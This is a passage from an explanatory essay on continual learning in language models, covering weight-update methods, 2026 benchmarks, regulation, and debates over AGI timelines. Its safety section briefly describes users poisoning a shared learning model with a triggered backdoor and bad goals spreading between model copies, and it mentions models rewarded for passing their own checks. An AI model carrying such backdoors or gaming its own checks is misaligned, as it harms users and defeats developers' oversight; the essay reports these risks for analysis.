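Here η is the step size. The layer then uses the updated weights to produce its output. Sun's team tested models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on predicting text. The models' predictions kept improving as the context grew, while those of Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The memory resets with every new text, so by itself this method is a form of context that needs less computation, and it doesn't let the model keep what it learned from earlier texts.

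Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model whose own weights stay frozen during use. For each token, the system computes a key and a value, roughly a label and the content to file under it, and the memory network predicts the value from the key. The gradient of the prediction error measures how surprising the token is, and more surprising tokens change the memory more. Some of that surprise carries over to the next tokens, so the memory also records what follows an unexpected event. Older contents gradually fade. Google's researchers tested versions with up to 760 million parameters and found that Titans could pick out facts hidden in texts of more than 2 million tokens more accurately than the designs they compared it with. For a working assistant, though, surprise is an imperfect guide to what matters, because a typing error can be more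 surprising than a client's usual request.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a model parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts respond immediately to new information, while the slow parts change little, which protects older knowledge. According to the publication Transformer, a model built this way, HOPE, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu said the idea was already around and the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Asked how far the work went towards continual learning, lead author Ali Behrouz said it might be enough but he doubted it.

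On-policy self-distillation tries to move what a model has learned in context into its weights. Suppose a model has worked with an accountant for a week and knows from their conversation that she files travel costs by project. A copy with the conversation in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without the conversation is the student. The student attempts a task. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher reads the answer so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

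loss = Σₜ KL(teacher's probabilities at token t ‖ student's probabilities at token t)

If the student gives the right project code a 5% chance and the teacher gives it 90%, the correction is strong. Where they agree, the student barely changes. With enough practice, the student should file the costs correctly without seeing the conversation.

Joshi and colleagues tested a version in which the teacher sees a worked solution instead of a conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks and chose the settings that best balanced learning and retention. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the new task and on a set of old abilities.

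| New task | Supervised fine-tuning: new / old | Self-distillation: new / old |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 |
| Tool use | +28.5 / −2.7 | +28.5 / −2.1 |
| US bar exam | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam, though it was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. Worked solutions are also much better training material than a typical week at work. If the model misunderstood the accountant, the student model will learn the misunderstanding. Patel accepts that the method depends on the model first learning the right things in context.

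### What the 2026 benchmarks found

A test of on-the-job learning has to distinguish a system that learns from one that was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on a series of problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh each time. They calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

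A system that scores 40 out of 100 without prior experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure column names and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

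Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, with its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. However, Mem0, which retrieves stored memories automatically, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them.

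Each series has only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything in context, whereas several years of work would not fit there. Newer models have also improved on these results. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, reports that Claude Fable did better than Opus and Sonnet. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, so their results don't show whether weight updates would work better than notes or context.

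Their problems also always contain something useful to learn, which ordinary work may not. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. It compared series designed so that later tasks reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows with series that don't guarantee reuse. Without guaranteed reuse, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse.

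The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, uses professional assignments with five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. Feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and agent software. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of assignments. Those last two figures reflect general ability as well as learning, so the 5.3-point gain is better evidence of how much experience helped.

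### What companies use

The clearest commercial example of continual weight updates is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits in the Cursor programming editor. According to Patel, it learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which edits programmers accept. However, all of this data trains one shared model towards one narrow goal.

Chatbot memory features mostly store text, as do the instruction files that coding agents keep between sessions. Google also lets customers customize its Gemini models by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original. But the adapter doesn't learn from daily use unless someone runs more training.

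Patel wrote in 2026 that he had not yet seen models learn different things for different users through continual weight updates, though his account doesn't rule out private trials at the leading labs. He also gives an economic reason why this kind of customization might start with large companies. A server is efficient when it runs many requests through the same weights at once, by his estimate more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3. One person with a separate set of weights might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. Adapters would reduce this problem because customers could still share the original model.

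### Safety when the weights keep changing

Developers test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. If the weights change after that, the results describe an earlier version of the model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning.

Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on a handful of examples cut its score on a safety test from 100% to zero. A similarly small amount of training on refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The damage can also be accidental. When Joshi and colleagues trained models on ordinary tasks such as chemistry, most of the loss was in abilities that require writing an answer. Their tests of these abilities included refusing harmful requests.

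If a shared model learns from all its users, a malicious user could also try to poison it by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of posts on AI safety, adds that during deployment a model could learn dangerous material that its developers had removed from the pretraining data. Bad goals that arose in one copy of a model could also spread to others through shared weights or memories.

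In *8 Predictions*, published in August 2026, Patel argues that continual learning undermines many proposals for regulating AI. These proposals assume that somebody can check a finished model before the company deploys it, but a model that learns every day is never finished. If governments want to evaluate AI providers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. He also thinks it would be unwise to lock in a safety regime now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year.

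He is right that a single test before release would be a poor safeguard for such a model. But a model that changes daily can also go wrong the day after a quarterly inspection. The posts on continual learning warn that testers may be unable to recreate months of accumulated memory, and that auditing deployed models often enough could be too expensive. Companies would therefore have to monitor their models between inspections and test important updates themselves. A law could require that without prescribing how the models learn.

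Patel predicts that labs will feel pressure to release their best models earlier, because a model kept inside the lab misses months of learning from customers. This is another reason not to wait, since rules introduced after labs have begun competing to release earlier will be harder to enforce. Meanwhile, most released models still have fixed weights, so testing them before release remains useful.

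Developers could let agents learn only through text, which people can inspect, but agents that also update their weights might outcompete them. Developers who update weights can save each version with a record of the data used to train it. If a model starts behaving badly, they can run the same tests on successive versions, find the update that caused the problem, and restore the version before it. The restored model will lack everything learned since then, unless the developers repeat the later updates without the bad data.

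## Does the lack of continual learning delay AGI?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's models fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in large part because they can't learn on the job. He defines AGI roughly as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He made this argument in June 2025 and has revised it several times since. In November 2026 he moved his forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, to 2030 or earlier. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities.

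### The argument of June 2025

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) started from his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. Language models tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and co-wrote essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. A human editor who started at 5 would improve, but the models stayed at 5. His argument has four premises:

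1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice. They build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies.
2. Language models don't improve this way. A model that has picked up Patel's style by the fifth paragraph of an essay has lost it by the next session.
3. Prompts and notes can't replace practice, just as nobody could learn the saxophone by reading what earlier beginners wrote down.
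4. There is no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, so it probably won't arrive within a few years.

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had been more optimistic on Patel's podcast. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies would automate white-collar work within five years, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Patel replied that in that case, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

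He also gave even odds to two forecasts. The first was that by 2028 an AI would do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

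For the same reason, Patel expected a sudden gain once somebody solved continual learning. An accountant's experience stays mostly with that accountant, but copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one AI would in effect learn every job at once. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the speed would depend on how much computation the learning required. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes. A lab that matched human learning with the same amount of computation as a human would therefore have vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. If learning from a few examples took far more computation than that, the gain would come more slowly.

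### Does useful work depend on learning on the job?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the inference that models are of limited use if they can't learn continually. He thought models stuck at their 2025 level would still transform the economy, because businesses would reorganize work around what the models do well. Some of Patel's trouble seemed to him like a "Skill Issue", because if a few paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could begin every session with a file of good examples.

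Mowshowitz also pointed out how much it costs to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency, and many employees take years to produce more than they cost. Hardly anyone had invested that much in training an AI for a single job. He thought the tax work would break down into short steps that are easy to check, and he was inclined to bet that both milestones would come sooner than Patel estimated.

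Greenblatt agreed with more of the argument. He too doubted that companies could automate most white-collar work without further AI progress. But he thought something other than a lack of continual learning held models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, they could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or planned badly.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, inferred from the labs' spending that they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon. The labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and Patel argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job.

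He also described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said they could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that building a training pipeline for each such task would take more work than it saved, because every lab prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of these tasks, which change from day to day.

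Patel's macrophage example is a better argument than the AI labs' spending on teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He grants that it makes sense to teach a common tool once, during training, even to a model that could learn it on the job, so the spending is weak evidence that models can't learn that way. But nobody will pay for a training run on one laboratory's slides. Mowshowitz's file of examples might work there, if someone in the laboratory can explain what makes a dot a macrophage or has enough labelled slides to show it.

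### Could context, notes or more training be enough?

Patel had also written that reinforcement learning is not the "deliberate, adaptive process" that human learning is. Greenblatt considered this a difference of degree. In his view, people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust a lot after a single case, and reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they learn less from each attempt. He thought AI was improving at both.

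In Interconnects' *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert compared AI development to aviation, writing that the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He wrote that language-model systems will "of course" learn continually, but not the way people do. In his view, models already have the basic ability, and labs need to keep scaling them and give them more context. *When Memories Get Good* similarly forecasts that this kind of learning should become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, because newer models are better at using their notes and ignoring irrelevant ones. Transformer reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sounded more hopeful than Patel in August 2025.

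In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel lays out the case for relying on context, then rejects it. He estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people. But the argument for context is that a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how well the model learns within a session. If new employees take six months to become productive, perhaps six months of work will one day fit in the context window.

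His first objection was that labs can't train a model to learn everything this way. They need tasks that they can check automatically and repeat thousands of times from the same starting point. Software is ideal, because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the code. Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout, so labs have to build imitation websites by hand. An election or a court case happens once, takes months, and can't be rerun to find out which decision mattered.

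Patel called it an open question whether training on repeatable tasks might still produce a general ability to learn. He cited a small piece of evidence against that possibility, a remark by Amodei that models can get worse when their context is longer than anything they trained on.

His second objection was that a model loses whatever it learns in context unless that learning reaches the weights. He estimates that labs use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and they learn very little from it, although real work exposes their models' mistakes. He also thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, so a perfect record of every working day would be the wrong thing to keep.

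Patel then sketched how this might look at the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the lab would distil the session into the shared weights. By then, experience from deployment would be the main source of improvement. This schedule was faster than his estimate in December, when he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

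The schedule depends on the model retaining what it has learned through repeated updates. On Patel's podcast in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, according to Zhang Yaqi of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but adds little new knowledge. A company would take about four years to make 200 weekly updates to a model, or about seven months if it updated the model daily.

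The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more fundamental objection to relying on context. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he considers a model trained to imitate people who are learning. Their brains change as they learn, but the model's weights are frozen after training. To imitate them, the model would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes using only its temporary activity.

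Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not go on to solve hard problems that the books don't cover. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, too few to build up all these concepts from nothing. A student who started from nothing would find the early chapters easy after some weeks, because her brain would have changed.

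One commenter on the post replied that a model could work out what a matrix is, write notes explaining it in a way suited to itself, and build on them at the next step. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material, which the model has to understand from scratch for every token. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning could, perhaps very inefficiently, teach a model to write explanations that its early layers process quickly.

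Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved. Byrnes limits his claim to models with frozen weights and excludes systems that keep retraining themselves. So even if he is right, his argument is a reason to update the weights, as Patel wants, not a reason to think that language models can never learn on the job.

### Could automated research find a method?

Some people who agreed that models lacked continual learning still disagreed about how long it would take to add. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also leaned towards long timelines, but suspected this was the kind of limitation that holds until someone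 discovers a "magic trick". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research on updating weights as a sign that methods for continual learning may be closer than most people assume.

In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario AI 2027, put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer and then take over AI research, after which innovations that had seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive within the same year. In the scenario, labs first add a weekly fine-tuning run, then a daily one, and later find a more elegant method.

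In December, Patel called this "super implausible" and compared it to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't believe automated researchers would find it while lacking a child's basic learning abilities.

A commenter who defended the AI 2027 scenario replied that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. The commenter argued that if they wrote all the code and were good at analysing experiments, they might compress 5 to 15 years of progress into 1 to 3. This is a good reply, because the automated researchers could test methods for continual learning without being able to learn continually themselves, though someone would still have to think of the right method to test.

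### What changed in November 2026

Patel (2026) accepted the route he had rejected eleven months earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Superintelligence would follow by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

Part of his evidence comes from inside the labs. The evaluation organization METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

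Progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas labs mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model. Douglas had told him that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel thinks a persistent AI that knows the whole literature could find such overlooked combinations of existing ideas.

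Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He still believes that models are less productive because they lack the ability to learn, and he considers them worse than people at almost everything. But he has dropped his premise that no fix is in sight and his December claim that AI can't find one until it learns as people do. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting AI to be generally capable in the way people are.

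Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. People do this much faster than current AI. If a new training method helps a system do it faster, the system has become a more efficient learner, whatever the game.

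Researchers can use games to measure sample efficiency, but games give clear and immediate feedback, while a video editor gets a few vague remarks a week. A learning method that does well on games might still fail on the job, and finding out would take months of employment.

Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings show AI speeding up AI research, but that people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is expert at everything. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow that step. Patel's own June 2026 essay supports them, as it argued that nobody can rerun an election thousands of times in a data centre. His new forecast requires automated researchers to find an algorithm that can learn politics from very few elections.

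In 2025 Lambert was more optimistic than Patel about continual learning, but he now expects less of AI than Patel does. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agreed that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years. He wrote that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". In September, O'Neill similarly suggested that further progress may require a fundamentally new method, which current AI may be unable to invent.

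Forecasters still disagree widely about timelines. On the September podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman estimated that AI would surpass top experts at all thinking work done on a computer in three to four years. Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In November, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

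### How the forecasts have held up

Nobody can score Patel's figure of 25%, because it assumed that progress would stop. His bets on 2028 and 2032 are still open. Douglas and Bricken's forecast comes due first. They expected that by the end of 2026 people could tell an AI to do their taxes and it would gather the records, chase the invoices and file the return. Patel's scepticism looked justified in mid-2026, when he was trying to explain why progress on computer use had been so slow compared with coding and mathematics.

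In December 2025 Patel proposed revenue as another test. He argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models as capable as human knowledge workers, and that the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning but before models could do all knowledge work.

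Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even $500 billion in annual AI revenue would be at most 5% of their wages. Revenue on that scale would show that models had become very useful, but not that they could replace most employees.

Neither revenue nor the tax forecast tests learning directly. A model could do a firm's taxes because its developers trained it on tax software and invoices, and companies would pay for that skill even if the model never improved with practice. The 2032 bet comes closer to testing learning. To check for it, Patel could compare an AI editor that had worked for him for six months with an identical copy starting fresh. Continual Learning Bench makes this comparison on a much smaller scale.
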